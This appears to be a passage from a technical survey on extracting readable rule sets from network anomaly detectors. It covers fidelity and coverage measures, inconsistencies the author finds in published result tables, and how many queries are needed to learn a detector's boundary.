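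With an anomaly detector, anchors explain alarms better than acceptances. If the detector accepts 99.9% of normal traffic and the random inputs come from that traffic, almost any single condition on an accepted flow has a precision above 95%. The method would return whichever condition has the most coverage, and the analyst would learn nothing. For a flagged flow, the method might find that very short gaps between packets make the detector flag 97% of otherwise normal flows. This explanation would be useful, but its coverage on normal traffic would be close to zero, so comparing coverage would be little help in choosing between such anchors.

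### Counterfactual rules from swapping one feature

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) presents RaMiCo, a method that builds counterfactual rules from real examples. RaMiCo pairs inputs from different classes, copies one feature value at a time from the second input into the first, and queries the model. If the label changes, RaMiCo records the feature and both values. It then averages the recorded values for each feature and pair of classes.

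Suppose three swaps change a label from flagged to normal by raising the mean packet size from 60 to 120 bytes, from 70 to 150 and from 80 to 180. The resulting rule would be that raising the mean packet size from about 70 to about 150 bytes makes a flow normal. The boundary could be anywhere between 80 and 120 bytes, but the rule does not show where. Bisecting each pair would narrow that range with few extra queries to the detector.

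RaMiCo draws its pairs from close to the boundary, from the centres of the classes, and at random, because each source reveals different rules. An isolation forest trained on the original data scores how unusual each swapped input is. To explain one decision, the method finds the nearest recorded examples and combines their rules.

Gagliardi and colleagues measured fidelity by making the changes the rules prescribe and checking whether the black box gave the predicted label. Across five data sets and two types of model, RaMiCo averaged 73.7%, compared with 61.3% for a 2024 version of LORE and 70.15% for rules from a single surrogate tree. They measured this on training data, and the surrogate tree won in four of the ten comparisons. On telephone customer data, RaMiCo's rules worked less than half the time.

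Changing one feature at a time keeps the rules short but misses decisions that depend on several features together. If small packets, short gaps and a short duration are each enough for an alarm, a flood attack with all three stays flagged when any one of them is changed, and RaMiCo records nothing for it. With a one-class detector, the flagged example in each pair would have to come from past alarms or artificial points.

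### Reading one alarm off a global rule set

Li and colleagues explain a single decision with the rules they have already extracted. They pass a flagged flow down the Interior Clustering Tree to find its region, compare the flow with that region's rule, and report the limits it breaks. A security expert then checks whether the broken limits agree with what is known about the attack. If they differ widely, the detector may have learned a shortcut like those found with Trustee.

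The examples use a one-class support vector machine and four attacks. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods its target with traffic, and cross-site scripting (XSS) plants malicious code in web pages. "Backward" packets travel from the server to the client.

| Attack | Limit for normal traffic | Attack's value | Breaks the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | mean packet size > 101.68 | 57.33 | yes |
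| DDoS | mean time between packets > 0.063 | 0.00063 | yes |
| DDoS | duration > 12.61 | 0.00126 | yes |
| XSS | mean packet size ≤ 185.30 | 185.30 | no |
| XSS | variance of packet size ≤ 107,333.64 | 87,446.91 | no |
| XSS | variance of backward packet size ≤ 87,446.91 | 87,446.91 | no |
| Password guessing | mean packet size ≤ 185.30 | 185.30 | no |
| Password guessing | variance of time between backward packets > 0.0970 | 0.0970 | yes, but equal to it |
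| Ransomware | mean packet size ≤ 186.62 | 186.62 | no |
| Ransomware | variance of packet size > 107,775.82 | 107,775.82 | yes, but equal to it |
| Ransomware | mean backward packet size > 194.58 | 194.58 | yes, but equal to it |

The DDoS explanation is convincing because one would expect a flood to consist of small packets sent rapidly over very short connections. The other examples do not work as printed. Five of the eleven values satisfy the limits they supposedly break, including all three for XSS, and three more equal a limit they should exceed. Seven values are identical to their limits, so someone probably copied limits into the column of attack values by mistake. Until Li and colleagues correct the table, only the DDoS rows show that the rules can explain an attack.

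To rank the broken limits, Li and colleagues give each feature a contribution. If the rule allows feature i to run from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

- wᵢ = 0 if xᵢ is within the limits;
- wᵢ = xᵢ − uᵢ if xᵢ is above the upper limit;
- wᵢ = lᵢ − xᵢ if xᵢ is below the lower limit.

For the DDoS flow, the contributions are 44.35 for packet size, 12.61 for duration and 0.062 for the time between packets. This ranking depends on the units. If the two times are in seconds and an analyst converts them to milliseconds, their contributions become about 12,609 and 62, and packet size drops from first place to last. As in the boundary search, the features need a common scale before they can be compared. One option is to divide each contribution by that feature's usual spread in normal traffic.

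An accepted flow breaks no limits, so all its contributions are zero. Li and colleagues suggest scoring its features by 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ) instead, which treats features with narrower ranges as more important. This score is the same for every flow that satisfies the rule. A packet size one byte inside its limit gets the same weight as one in the middle of the range, although the first is much closer to causing an alarm.

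Li and colleagues compared their explanations with LIME's by setting the top-ranked features of normal flows to zero and counting how many flows the detector then flagged. On TON-IoT, changing fewer than five of their top-ranked features turned every flow into an alarm, while LIME needed more. On some other data sets, the two methods performed similarly. Because the test used only normal flows, it presumably evaluated the score based on range width and not the formula for alarms. Zero is also an extreme value for many features, so the test may favour features for which zero is abnormal, whether or not they mattered to the original decision.

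### The smallest change that makes an input normal

The same rules can produce counterfactuals. For each rule, Li and colleagues move every feature that breaks a limit to a point slightly inside it:

- new xᵢ = lᵢ + δᵢ if xᵢ is too low;
- new xᵢ = uᵢ − δᵢ if xᵢ is too high;
- new xᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

The margin δᵢ is a fixed share of the range, for example 5% of uᵢ − lᵢ. Among the results that count as normal, they choose the one with the lowest cost:

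cost = α × (sum of the absolute changes) + (1 − α) × (number of features changed)

with α = 0.5. Suppose a flagged flow averages 60 bytes per packet and lasts 1 second, and there are two rules for normal traffic.

| Rule | New packet size | New duration | Cost with duration in seconds | Cost with duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–900 bytes, 10–60 s | 140 bytes | 12.5 s | 46.75 | 41.10 |
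| 40–80 bytes, 100–300 s | 60 bytes | 110 s | 55.00 | 1.41 |

The first rule gives the lower-cost change when time is measured in seconds, but the second gives a much lower-cost change when it is measured in minutes. Units matter as much as they do for the contributions, and with unscaled features the number of changes barely affects the cost. The margin also requires both an upper and a lower limit, because a range with no upper limit has infinite width.

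Li and colleagues compared their method with DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals for each input. They report that their rules found a valid counterfactual for more anomalies and needed smaller changes to the input. They also claim higher validity, the share of proposed inputs that the detector classifies as normal, but both methods scored 1.00 throughout on CIC-IDS2017. A method that discards proposals not classified as normal should score high on validity, so the share of anomalies with at least one valid counterfactual is more informative.

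A counterfactual for a network attack describes how to evade the detector, just as one for a refused loan shows the applicant what to change. This can help a security team judge how much protection the detector offers. If a flooding attack can pass as normal traffic only by sending packets a hundred times more slowly, it loses most of its effect. But if padding each packet with a few extra bytes is enough, the detector has a serious weakness.

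### Merging local rules into a global set

Local explanations can also be combined into a global rule set. Guidotti and colleagues named this as future work for LORE in 2018, and Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues published a method for it, GLocalX, in 2021. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX as merging similar local explanations hierarchically. This kind of merging starts with one explanation per input, combines similar ones, and then combines the results.

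Suppose one local rule accepts packets of 100 to 300 bytes and another accepts 400 to 600, and each covers 10% of traffic with 99% precision. A merged rule for 100 to 600 bytes also covers the gap between them. If the gap holds 6% of traffic and the detector accepts only half of it, the merged rule covers 26% of traffic, but its precision falls to about 88% (22.8/26). Keeping the two rules separate preserves the precision but leaves the gap uncovered. When two rules overlap, merging them by keeping only the region they share avoids doubtful areas but reduces coverage. Losing either precision or coverage lowers the fidelity of the allowlist.

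The extra area is harmless if the detector accepts all of it. Random queries can check this, as they can for the boxes around regions, but thousands of local rules make millions of possible pairs to check. Producing the local rules also takes many queries. With 1,000 candidates and 10 generations, LORE may use around 10,000 for each input it explains.

Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of anchors that together cover as many inputs as possible, without merging them. In their tests, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the inputs. That summary can help a person, but an allowlist that missed half of normal traffic would be useless. Two anchors can also apply to the same input and predict different labels, although Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare.

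When Li and colleagues combined LIME explanations of detectors trained on CIC-IDS2017, the combined explanations accepted 99% of normal flows for the isolation forest but only 0.14% for the autoencoder.

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, merge rules to settle disagreements between explanation methods about a single decision, not to describe the whole model. They turn the scores that LIME and other methods give to each feature into rules with upper and lower limits. They then combine the rules for one input into a single rule, weighing coverage, reliability and length.

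Working from global to local avoids the merging problem. *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each, which then explains any input in that box without further queries. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) takes a middle course, training a readable global model to agree with many local explanations. The paper cautions that such a model is still a stand-in and may not fully reproduce the black box's reasoning.

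## Measuring fidelity and coverage

Researchers judge a global rule set mainly by its fidelity to the detector. Published fidelities for anomaly detectors are often above 99%, but they depend heavily on the mix of inputs in the test set, and some contradict each other.

### The published evaluations

Li and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on three data sets of network flows, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and TON-IoT. For each one they trained an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest on normal traffic only. They compared their rules with five baselines:

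- the clustered boxes of Barbado and colleagues;
- the decision tree of Bastani and colleagues;
- Trustee;
- LIME explanations combined into a global one;
- knowledge distillation, which here fits a decision tree to the detector's scores.

Li and colleagues reprint these results unchanged in *Ano2Rule* (2026) and add a fourth data set, CIC-IoT. The table gives the fidelity of their rules, with the best baseline's fidelity in brackets.

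| Data set | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9835 (0.6918) | 0.9620 (0.8232) | 0.9275 (0.9189) | 1.00 (0.9729) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.9954 (0.5838) | 0.8962 (0.6814) | 0.9929 (0.6051) | 0.9947 (0.9546) |
| TON-IoT | 0.9996 (0.9750) | 0.9995 (0.8289) | 0.9511 (0.8139) | 1.00 (0.8963) |
| CIC-IoT | 0.9265 (0.8975) | 0.9310 (0.9595) | 0.9670 (0.9120) | 0.8880 (0.8905) |

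On the three older data sets, fidelity ranges from 0.8962 to 1.00 and is higher than every baseline's. On CIC-IoT it ranges from 0.888 to 0.967, and two of the four detectors have a baseline with higher fidelity, Trustee for the variational autoencoder and, very slightly, Bastani and colleagues' tree for the isolation forest. The text of *Ano2Rule* reports that every fidelity is above 0.95 and more than half are above 0.99, but in its table five of the 16 are below 0.95 and only seven are above 0.99.

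Every method could use only normal data, which put the baselines at a disadvantage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how tree methods such as Trustee perform on the mixed traffic that suits them. Li and colleagues warn that the baselines may be unreliable in this setting.

Zhang and colleagues used the same types of detector and the same baselines in 2024. On CIC-IDS2017, their rules' fidelity ranged from 0.9431 for the autoencoder to 0.9966 for the isolation forest. For variational autoencoders trained on other data, they report 0.9936 on TON-IoT, 0.9913 on KDD Cup 99 (an old intrusion data set) and 0.998 on malicious web pages. Results were lower outside network security, at 0.9335 for credit card fraud and 0.8421 for breast cancer. LIME scored 0.8333 on the breast cancer data. The two breast cancer scores are consistent with 96 and 95 matches in 114 test cases, which would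 be a difference of one patient.

Clean training traffic is hard to obtain, so Li and colleagues also ran a noise test in 2023. They contaminated up to 10% of the training data, using random noise in one experiment and mislabelled attacks in the other. Fidelity stayed above 0.95 in 36 of the 40 results. Random noise caused all four exceptions. The one-class support vector machine fell to 0.9148 with 1% noise and 0.8960 with 3%, and the isolation forest fell to 0.7732 with 5% and 0.5148 with 10%. With mislabelled attacks, fidelity never fell below 0.99.

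That last result offers limited reassurance, because a detector trained on mislabelled attacks may learn to accept them, and rules that match it will accept them too. Fidelity would stay high while attacks got through, and the test results don't include how many attacks the rules caught. The figures also look doubtful. With 0% noise the two experiments are identical, but the autoencoder scores 0.9829 in one and 0.9997 in the other. For each of the four detectors, the results with 1% and 3% mislabelled attacks are the same to four decimal places.

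### How the mix of test inputs changes fidelity

Fidelity is a weighted average. If the detector accepts a share q of the test inputs, then

fidelity = q × (agreement on accepted inputs) + (1 − q) × (agreement on flagged inputs).

Coverage is the fraction of test inputs accepted by the detector that the rule set also accepts. When q, the share of test inputs the detector accepts, is close to 1, fidelity depends almost entirely on coverage, and disagreement on the flagged inputs barely lowers it.

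The autoencoder on CIC-IoT shows the effect. Barbado and colleagues' rules accepted every test flow there and had a fidelity of 0.889, so the autoencoder must have accepted 88.9% of the flows. Ano2Rule scored 0.9265. It therefore closed about a third of the gap between a rule set that flags nothing and a perfect match:

(0.9265 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889) = 0.34.

The published rates can also be used to calculate the two kinds of agreement separately. They are consistent with a test set of 2,000 flows with 202 attacks, although the paper gives the share of attacks in CIC-IoT as 41.49%. The autoencoder flagged 222 flows. Ano2Rule's rules flagged 295 (165 attacks and 130 normal flows) and differed from the autoencoder on 147. If b is the number of flows that both flagged, then 295 + 222 − 2b = 147, so b is 185. The same calculation works for two of the baselines.

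| Rule set | Fidelity | Agreement on accepted flows | Agreement on flagged flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.8890 | 100% | 0% |
| Trustee | 0.8865 | 98.5% | 9.9% |
| Bastani and colleagues | 0.8975 | 99.5% | 11.7% |
| Ano2Rule | 0.9265 | 93.8% | 83.3% |

Here the overall figure understates Ano2Rule's advantage in reproducing the autoencoder's alarms. Ano2Rule's fidelity is only three points above that of Bastani and colleagues' tree, but it reproduced 185 of the 222 alarms, compared with 26 for the tree. It also raised 110 alarms that the autoencoder did not, compared with nine for the tree.

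A different mix of traffic would reverse the ranking. If the rates in the table also held on a live network where the autoencoder accepts 99.9% of flows, fidelity would be 0.938 for Ano2Rule and 0.994 for the tree. A rule set that flags nothing would score higher than both, at 0.999.

The 2023 test sets had the opposite mix. On CIC-IDS2017, some baseline rules accepted every flow and were right 6.7% of the time, so that share of the test flows was normal, compared with 70% of the full data set. The normal share was 5% on TON-IoT. With so many attacks, a rule set can score well by flagging nearly everything. LIME was the best baseline for the variational autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, with a fidelity of 0.8232. Its rules flagged 93% of the attacks but also 99.9% of the normal flows, so they would have been unusable on a real network.

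Bastani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring fidelity with the F1 score. If "flagged" is the positive label, F1 ignores inputs that both the rules and the detector accept. For the autoencoder on CIC-IoT, F1 would be 0 for a rule set that flags nothing, 0.20 for their tree and 0.72 for Ano2Rule. F1 still depends on the mix of inputs, because a fixed rate of false alarms lowers it more when real alarms are rare. It is also not comparable with simple agreement, so readers cannot compare the fidelities in the 2017 paper with those in the later ones.

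### Checking the tables against each other

A rule set's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of normal inputs it accepts. Together with fidelity, these rates limit the possible values of the other numbers in a table, and several published results fall outside those limits.

On CIC-IDS2017 with the one-class support vector machine, Li and colleagues report both rates as 1.00 for Trustee and for their own method. Two rule sets that label every flow correctly give identical labels, so they must agree with the detector equally often. But the reported fidelities are 0.539 for Trustee and 0.9275 for their method, which is impossible on the same test set.

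The figures in the appendix suggest that both rows contain errors. Trustee's rules have an accuracy of 0.5509 there, so they cannot have been right on every flow. The 2023 method's rules have an accuracy of 0.933 and a recall of 1, so they caught every attack and all their mistakes were normal flows flagged as attacks. Those mistakes make up 6.7% of the test set, the same share as the normal flows, so the rules must have flagged every flow as an attack.

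The fidelity also suggests that the rule set flags every flow. Barbado and colleagues' rules accepted everything and scored 0.0725 on this detector, so the detector accepted 7.25% of the flows. A rule set that flags everything would score 1 − 0.0725 = 0.9275, which is exactly the published result. On TON-IoT the corresponding figures are 0.0489 and 0.9511, which also sum to 1, and the accuracy and recall are again consistent with rules that flag every flow.

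If this reading is correct, the true negative rate on CIC-IDS2017 was 0 instead of 1.00, and the extracted rules contained no information about this detector's boundary. The DDoS explanation described earlier, which Li and colleagues took from a one-class support vector machine, would also be weaker, because a normal flow would have broken at least one limit too.

The perfect fidelity scores for the isolation forest conflict with other published figures. On CIC-IDS2017, rules that accepted everything matched the forest on 12.62% of flows, so the forest accepted 12.62%. The published rates imply that the 2023 method's rules accepted only about 6.9%. They must have disagreed with the forest on at least 5.7% of flows, so their fidelity was at most about 0.943, but the table gives 1.00. The same calculation for TON-IoT gives a maximum of about 0.98, where the table also gives 1.00.

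The autoencoder results are more convincing. On TON-IoT, the published rates, accuracy and fidelity are consistent with each other. A rule set that flags everything would have a fidelity of about 0.95 there, so a fidelity of 0.9996 closes about 99% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On CIC-IDS2017, a fidelity of 0.9835 closes roughly 85% of the corresponding gap. The mix of test inputs does not explain these strong results.

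The 2024 paper has more serious errors in its baselines. On the one-class support vector machine, Barbado and colleagues' method scores 0.997, compared with 0.0725 in the 2023 paper. A different detector is unlikely to explain the change, because Trustee and knowledge distillation scored almost the same in both papers (0.539 and 0.5389 for Trustee, 0.3620 and 0.3621 for knowledge distillation). As printed, Barbado and colleagues' method and Bastani and colleagues' tree (1.00) both beat Zhang and colleagues' method (0.9704), although Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as consistently better than the baselines. The tree's score cannot be right either. Its true positive rate is 1.00 and its true negative rate is 0.00, so it flagged everything, and it could match the detector perfectly only if the detector also flagged everything.

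In 15 of the 2024 paper's baseline results, fidelity equals the true positive rate. This would happen if someone had calculated fidelity on attacks alone or copied the wrong column. On the web pages, Trustee's rules caught no attacks and accepted 99.95% of normal pages, and their reported fidelity is 0.00. But about 98% of the pages in that data set are normal, and the paper gives the detector's accuracy as 0.9975. If the test set had the same mix, the rules must have matched the detector on at least 97% of pages.

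Correcting this error nearly removes the new method's advantage on the web pages. The printed fidelity there is 0.8378 for Bastani and colleagues' tree and 0.998 for Zhang and colleagues' method, but the tree's published rates imply at least 0.994.

Some rows also look like copies. For the variational autoencoder, all four of Zhang and colleagues' results are the same on CIC-IoT as on CIC-IDS2017, and so are LIME's. One row for Barbado and colleagues' method on CIC-IoT reappears in *Ano2Rule* with a fidelity of 0.3644. With 2,000 test flows, fidelity must be a multiple of 0.0005, so that value is impossible.

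No independent team seems to have published a replication. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers come from overlapping groups, as does *Genos*, in which Li and colleagues compared their rules with Bastani and colleagues' tree, Trustee and a third tree method, Mousika. Another team could settle many of these questions by rerunning the public code for the 2023 method and publishing, for each result, how many inputs the detector and the rules both accept, how many both flag, how many only the detector flags and how many only the rules flag.

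### Agreement near the boundary

Even a correct fidelity can hide a badly placed boundary. Suppose 98% of test inputs are far from the decision boundary and the rules match the detector on 99.5% of them. On the remaining 2%, close to the boundary, the rules match it half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Fidelity is still

0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.985.

Raising agreement near the boundary from 50% to 90% would add only 0.8 percentage points to overall agreement. A change that small is easy to miss among the differences between runs, although it could determine whether an attacker can evade the rules.

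An analyst with access to scores can measure fidelity near the boundary separately by sorting the test inputs by their distance from the threshold, |f(x) − φ|, and calculating agreement for the closest 1% or 5%. Agreement should be reported separately for each side of the boundary, because rules that are slightly too strict and rules that are slightly too loose fail on opposite sides. If the detector returns only labels, the analyst can bisect lines between accepted and flagged inputs to find where they cross the boundary, then test the rules at a fixed distance on either side of each crossing. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 evaluations give no such figures.

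The papers' "robustness" measure does not adequately test fidelity near the boundary. In *Genos*, Li and colleagues define it as the share of slightly altered inputs on which the rules still match the detector. Most test inputs are too far from the boundary for a slight change to matter, so this mostly measures ordinary fidelity again. Zhang and colleagues' formula ignores the detector and compares the rules' labels before and after the change. By that formula, a rule set that accepts everything is perfectly robust. The published tables give such rule sets robustness scores of 0.00, 0.50 and 0.70, so the scores apparently come from a different calculation.

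### Boxes in many dimensions

With more features, a box becomes a much worse match for a rounded normal region. Suppose the detector accepts a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The largest cube inside the ball has sides of length 2/√d, and the smallest cube around it has sides of length 2. The ball's volume is

V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The cube inside therefore covers (2/√d)^d / V of the ball, and the ball fills V / 2^d of the cube around it.

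| Features | Share of the ball covered by the largest cube inside | Share of the smallest cube around the ball that the ball fills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 5 | 11% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 0.000002% |

The corners cause the mismatch, as they did for the square and the disk, but here they hold nearly all of the larger cube's volume. Each corner is √d from the centre, or about 3.2 with ten features.

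A cube of intermediate size helps only a little. With ten features, the cube with the smallest mismatch covers about 30% of the ball, and about a quarter of that cube is outside the ball. Several boxes fit better than one, but the number needed grows quickly. Cutting each of ten features into three intervals gives 59,049 boxes.

These figures are compatible with published fidelities above 99% because volume counts every point equally, while real traffic is not spread evenly through the space. Suppose ten independent features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that accepts everything within 5.44 of the centre accepts 99.9% of normal inputs. A rule that limits each feature to between −3.89 and 3.89 also accepts 99.9%. The two can disagree on at most 0.2% of normal inputs, so fidelity on normal traffic is at least 99.8%. However, the rule's box has 14 times the volume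 of the detector's ball, so at least 93% of the box lies outside the detector's normal region.

Recorded attacks often raise the agreement between the rules and the detector because many of them are far outside the normal range on at least one feature. In Li and colleagues' example, the DDoS flow was so short that its label would be the same if the rule's duration limit were 5 or 20 seconds instead of 12.61.

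Real features also depend on each other, so the data may vary in far fewer directions than there are features. And if a detector uses only three features in a given region, finding a rule there is only a three-dimensional problem, even if the data set has 80 columns.

The corners still matter for security because an attacker who knows the limits could build an input there that the rules accept and the detector would reject. In the example with ten features, an input three standard deviations above average on every feature satisfies every limit, but it is 9.5 from the centre, well beyond the detector's boundary at 5.44. Normal traffic with independent features would almost never produce such an input, and a test set of recorded attacks may not contain one either.

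For this reason, coverage and precision should be reported with the source of the inputs. Among inputs that satisfy the rule in the example, the detector accepts nearly all of those from normal traffic but fewer than 8% of those drawn uniformly from the box. The traffic figure helps predict how often the rules and the detector will differ in ordinary use, while the uniform figure shows how far the rules allow unusual inputs that the detector would reject. An analyst should remove impossible flows from the uniform points before counting.

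### What an evaluation should report

Four additions would make a published fidelity much easier to interpret:

- **Agreement on accepted and flagged inputs, separately.** With both figures and their counts, readers can calculate fidelity for the mix of traffic on their own network.
- **Agreement near the boundary.** The evaluation should say how it chose the inputs and how far they are from the threshold.
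- **A trivial baseline.** This is the higher of two fidelities, one for a rule set that flags everything and one for a rule set that flags nothing. It would have exposed the one-class support vector machine results at once.
- **The number and length of the rules.** A staircase of small boxes can match almost any boundary if nobody has to read it.

Zhang and colleagues report the size of their rule sets for three types of detector on three data sets. They extracted 13 to 23 rules per detector, with an average of 3 to 5 conditions per rule. Five of the nine averages are exactly 5, which suggests that their software limits each rule to five conditions. The 2023 and 2026 papers don't give the number of rules behind their fidelity tables, so readers cannot tell how many were needed to reach a fidelity of 0.9835 on CIC-IDS2017.

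Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, report both fidelity and rule size for rules extracted from a different kind of model, one that classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They first find a minimal set of input features that is enough to fix each prediction, then fit decision trees to those sets. They report improvements over an earlier method of up to 30.2% in fidelity and up to 83.8% in the number of rules. These are best cases and may come from different data sets, so a fair comparison needs both figures for each data set.

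## What a finite number of queries can guarantee

A detector with continuous features has infinitely many possible inputs, and an analyst can query only finitely many of them. How much the analyst can infer about the rest depends on what they can assume about the detector.

### One box

Suppose the normal region is a single box and the analyst has one flow inside it. In a box, the limit on one feature does not depend on the others. The analyst can therefore hold 79 of 80 features fixed, bisect along the remaining one in both directions, and repeat this for every feature. At ten queries per face, the search takes

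80 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 queries.

Bisection takes ten queries to place a face at one of 1,024 positions, so placing all 160 faces of a box takes 1,600 queries. No method that sees only labels can guarantee the same precision with fewer. There are 2^1,600 possible boxes, and in the worst case each label leaves at least half of the remaining boxes possible, so identifying the right one takes at least 1,600 labels.

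Small errors at the faces add up, though. Suppose the box spans the middle half of each feature's range and the starting flow is at the box's centre. If the analyst sets every limit at the last accepted value, each face can be off by 1/1,024 of the box's width, and the rule could miss up to 14% of the box's volume. Seven more queries per face, bringing the total to 2,720, would cut this to about 0.1%.

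These queries do not test whether the region is a box. A search from the centre of a ball gets the same labels as one from the centre of the smallest cube around it, although the ball fills very little of that cube when there are many features.

### Several boxes

Learning theorists study the general problem as exact learning, in a framework associated with Dana Angluin. The framework has two main kinds of query, which *Learning Union of Integer Hypercubes with Queries (Technical Report)* (2021) defines for sets of boxes. A membership query returns the label of one input. An equivalence query tests a whole rule set and returns either confirmation or a counterexample, which is an input that the rule set labels wrongly.

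An analyst can make only membership queries, which test whether the detector accepts a given input, and these cannot efficiently rule out an extra box. Suppose the analyst has found one box and divides each of ten features into ten intervals, making ten billion cells. If the detector also accepts one cell outside that box, it could be any cell the analyst has not tried. An equivalence query, which tests whether a proposed rule matches the detector on every input, would reveal the error immediately.

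Random testing can replace equivalence queries if the analyst tolerates a small error rate. The analyst compares the rule set with the detector on random inputs and uses the first mismatch as the counterexample. If enough inputs produce no mismatch, the analyst accepts the rule set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the general result that any class that can be learned exactly and efficiently with membership and equivalence queries can also be learned approximately and efficiently with membership queries and random examples.

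It is less clear whether an efficient method of either kind exists for rule sets. When every feature is yes or no, a rule set is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and the 2021 report on boxes describes learning such formulas as a long-standing open problem in almost all major models. More is known about decision trees. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) cites a 1993 method by Nader Bshouty that uses queries to learn any function a small tree can compute. The method runs in polynomial time, which means the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. However, it outputs a formula with three layers of "and" and "or", which is harder to read than a tree.

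Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, count the queries needed to label n known points that lie in k boxes with d features. In their setting each box has its own label, so two points with the same label settle every point in the smallest box around them. Their method repeatedly queries a random point whose label is still uncertain. It needs on the order of

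k × d × log(n/kd)

queries, and no method can do better in general. For a million flows, 80 features and 20 boxes, their upper bound is about 60,000 queries on average, or 6% of the flows. If the boxes are the leaves of a tree with a fixed number of leaves, the count falls to the order of d + log n.

Neither result carries over to a detector, because all its accepted boxes share the label "normal". A detector that accepts flows of 100 and 1,000 bytes may still flag one of 500. Black and colleagues note that trees with only two labels can require a number of queries proportional to n. For example, if a tree with three leaves flags exactly one of a million flows sorted by packet size, the analyst may have to query almost all of them to find it. If the tree gave flows smaller than the exception a different label from larger ones, bisection would find the exception in about 20 queries.

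### What random testing guarantees

Random testing needs no assumption about the detector's shape. Let p be the share of inputs on which the rules and the detector disagree. The probability that n independent random draws contain no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000,

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.0497.

If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run of 3,000 draws would happen less than 5% of the time. An analyst who sees one can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. More generally, after a clean run of n draws, the analyst can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

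Estimating fidelity when there are some disagreements takes more draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured fidelity differs from the true one by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting t to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 draws. That is enough even in the worst case, when fidelity is near 50%. When fidelity is near 98%, the normal approximation gives a margin of one percentage point with only about 750 draws. For a test set of 2,000 flows, the size that the published CIC-IoT results imply, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of about three percentage points.

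The number of features appears in neither calculation, so testing rules on 80 features takes no more draws than testing them on two. But the analyst has to fix the rule set before drawing the test inputs. Someone who tries 1,000 rule sets and keeps one that matches every draw needs about 9,900 draws, not 3,000, for the same guarantee. Searching all 2^1,600 boxes this way would take about 1.1 million draws. Bisection finds the right box with 1,600 queries because the analyst chooses each query instead of drawing it at random.

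Both bounds hold only for the distribution the analyst sampled. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in live traffic as in the test traffic, a disagreement rate below 0.1% in testing stays below 1% in use. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker, who can find one input that the rules wrongly accept and send it repeatedly.

### Pockets that random testing misses

Suppose the detector accepts a small pocket of inputs that the rules flag, or flags one that they accept. If the pocket holds 0.01% of inputs, 10,000 random draws miss it with probability

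0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the extracted rules disagree with the detector in a pocket containing 0.01% of flows, it takes about 30,000 random draws to reduce the chance of missing the pocket to 5%. On a network with a million flows a day, such a pocket would affect about 100 of them. A few mislabelled attacks in the training data could create one.

Pockets that real traffic seldom reaches are much harder to find. With ten features, a cube that spans a tenth of each feature's range fills one ten-billionth of the space. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 30 billion uniform draws, or almost a year at 1,000 queries a second.

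After any finite number of queries, however well chosen, two detectors can give the same label at every queried point but differ somewhere between those points. Only an assumption about the detector can rule this out.

If the detector's score can change only so fast, one query can guarantee the result for nearby inputs. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the threshold φ is 0.20, and the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. If a query returns a score of 0.50, the detector must accept every input within 0.15 of it, because the score can fall by at most 0.30 over that distance. Even if every query returned 0.50, an evenly spaced grid would need 25 queries to cover two features and about 26 billion to cover ten. Queries closer to the boundary guarantee the result over a smaller region. The analyst also has to know the limit on the slope, which the analyst cannot see in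 a black box. An isolation forest has no such limit because its score jumps at each cut.

A region is **convex** if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex normal region has no flagged pocket inside it and no separate accepted pocket elsewhere. Convexity is an unrealistic assumption for a server whose web and database flows form separate clusters.

**Monotonicity.** A detector is monotone if raising a feature can change its label only from flagged to normal. If one flow is flagged, then every flow that is lower on all features is also flagged. Koch and colleagues credit Leslie Valiant with an efficient query method for monotone DNF formulas. Network detectors often break this assumption too, since packets can be suspiciously small or large.

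Knowing a detector's type helps only if it leaves few possibilities. An isolation forest with 100 trees and 255 cuts per tree has up to 25,500 cuts, or an average of about 319 for each of 80 features. Those cuts can divide the feature space into about 10^200 cells, far too many to query one by one.

An analyst who cannot justify any of these assumptions can still decide how small a pocket is worth finding. If a random draw lands in a pocket of that size with probability w, about 3/w draws give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

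### Why finding a small tree is hard

Koch and colleagues note that the number of random labeled examples needed to learn a tree with s leaves over n yes-or-no features grows only as s × log n. Finding a small tree that fits those examples is difficult because of the computation it requires.

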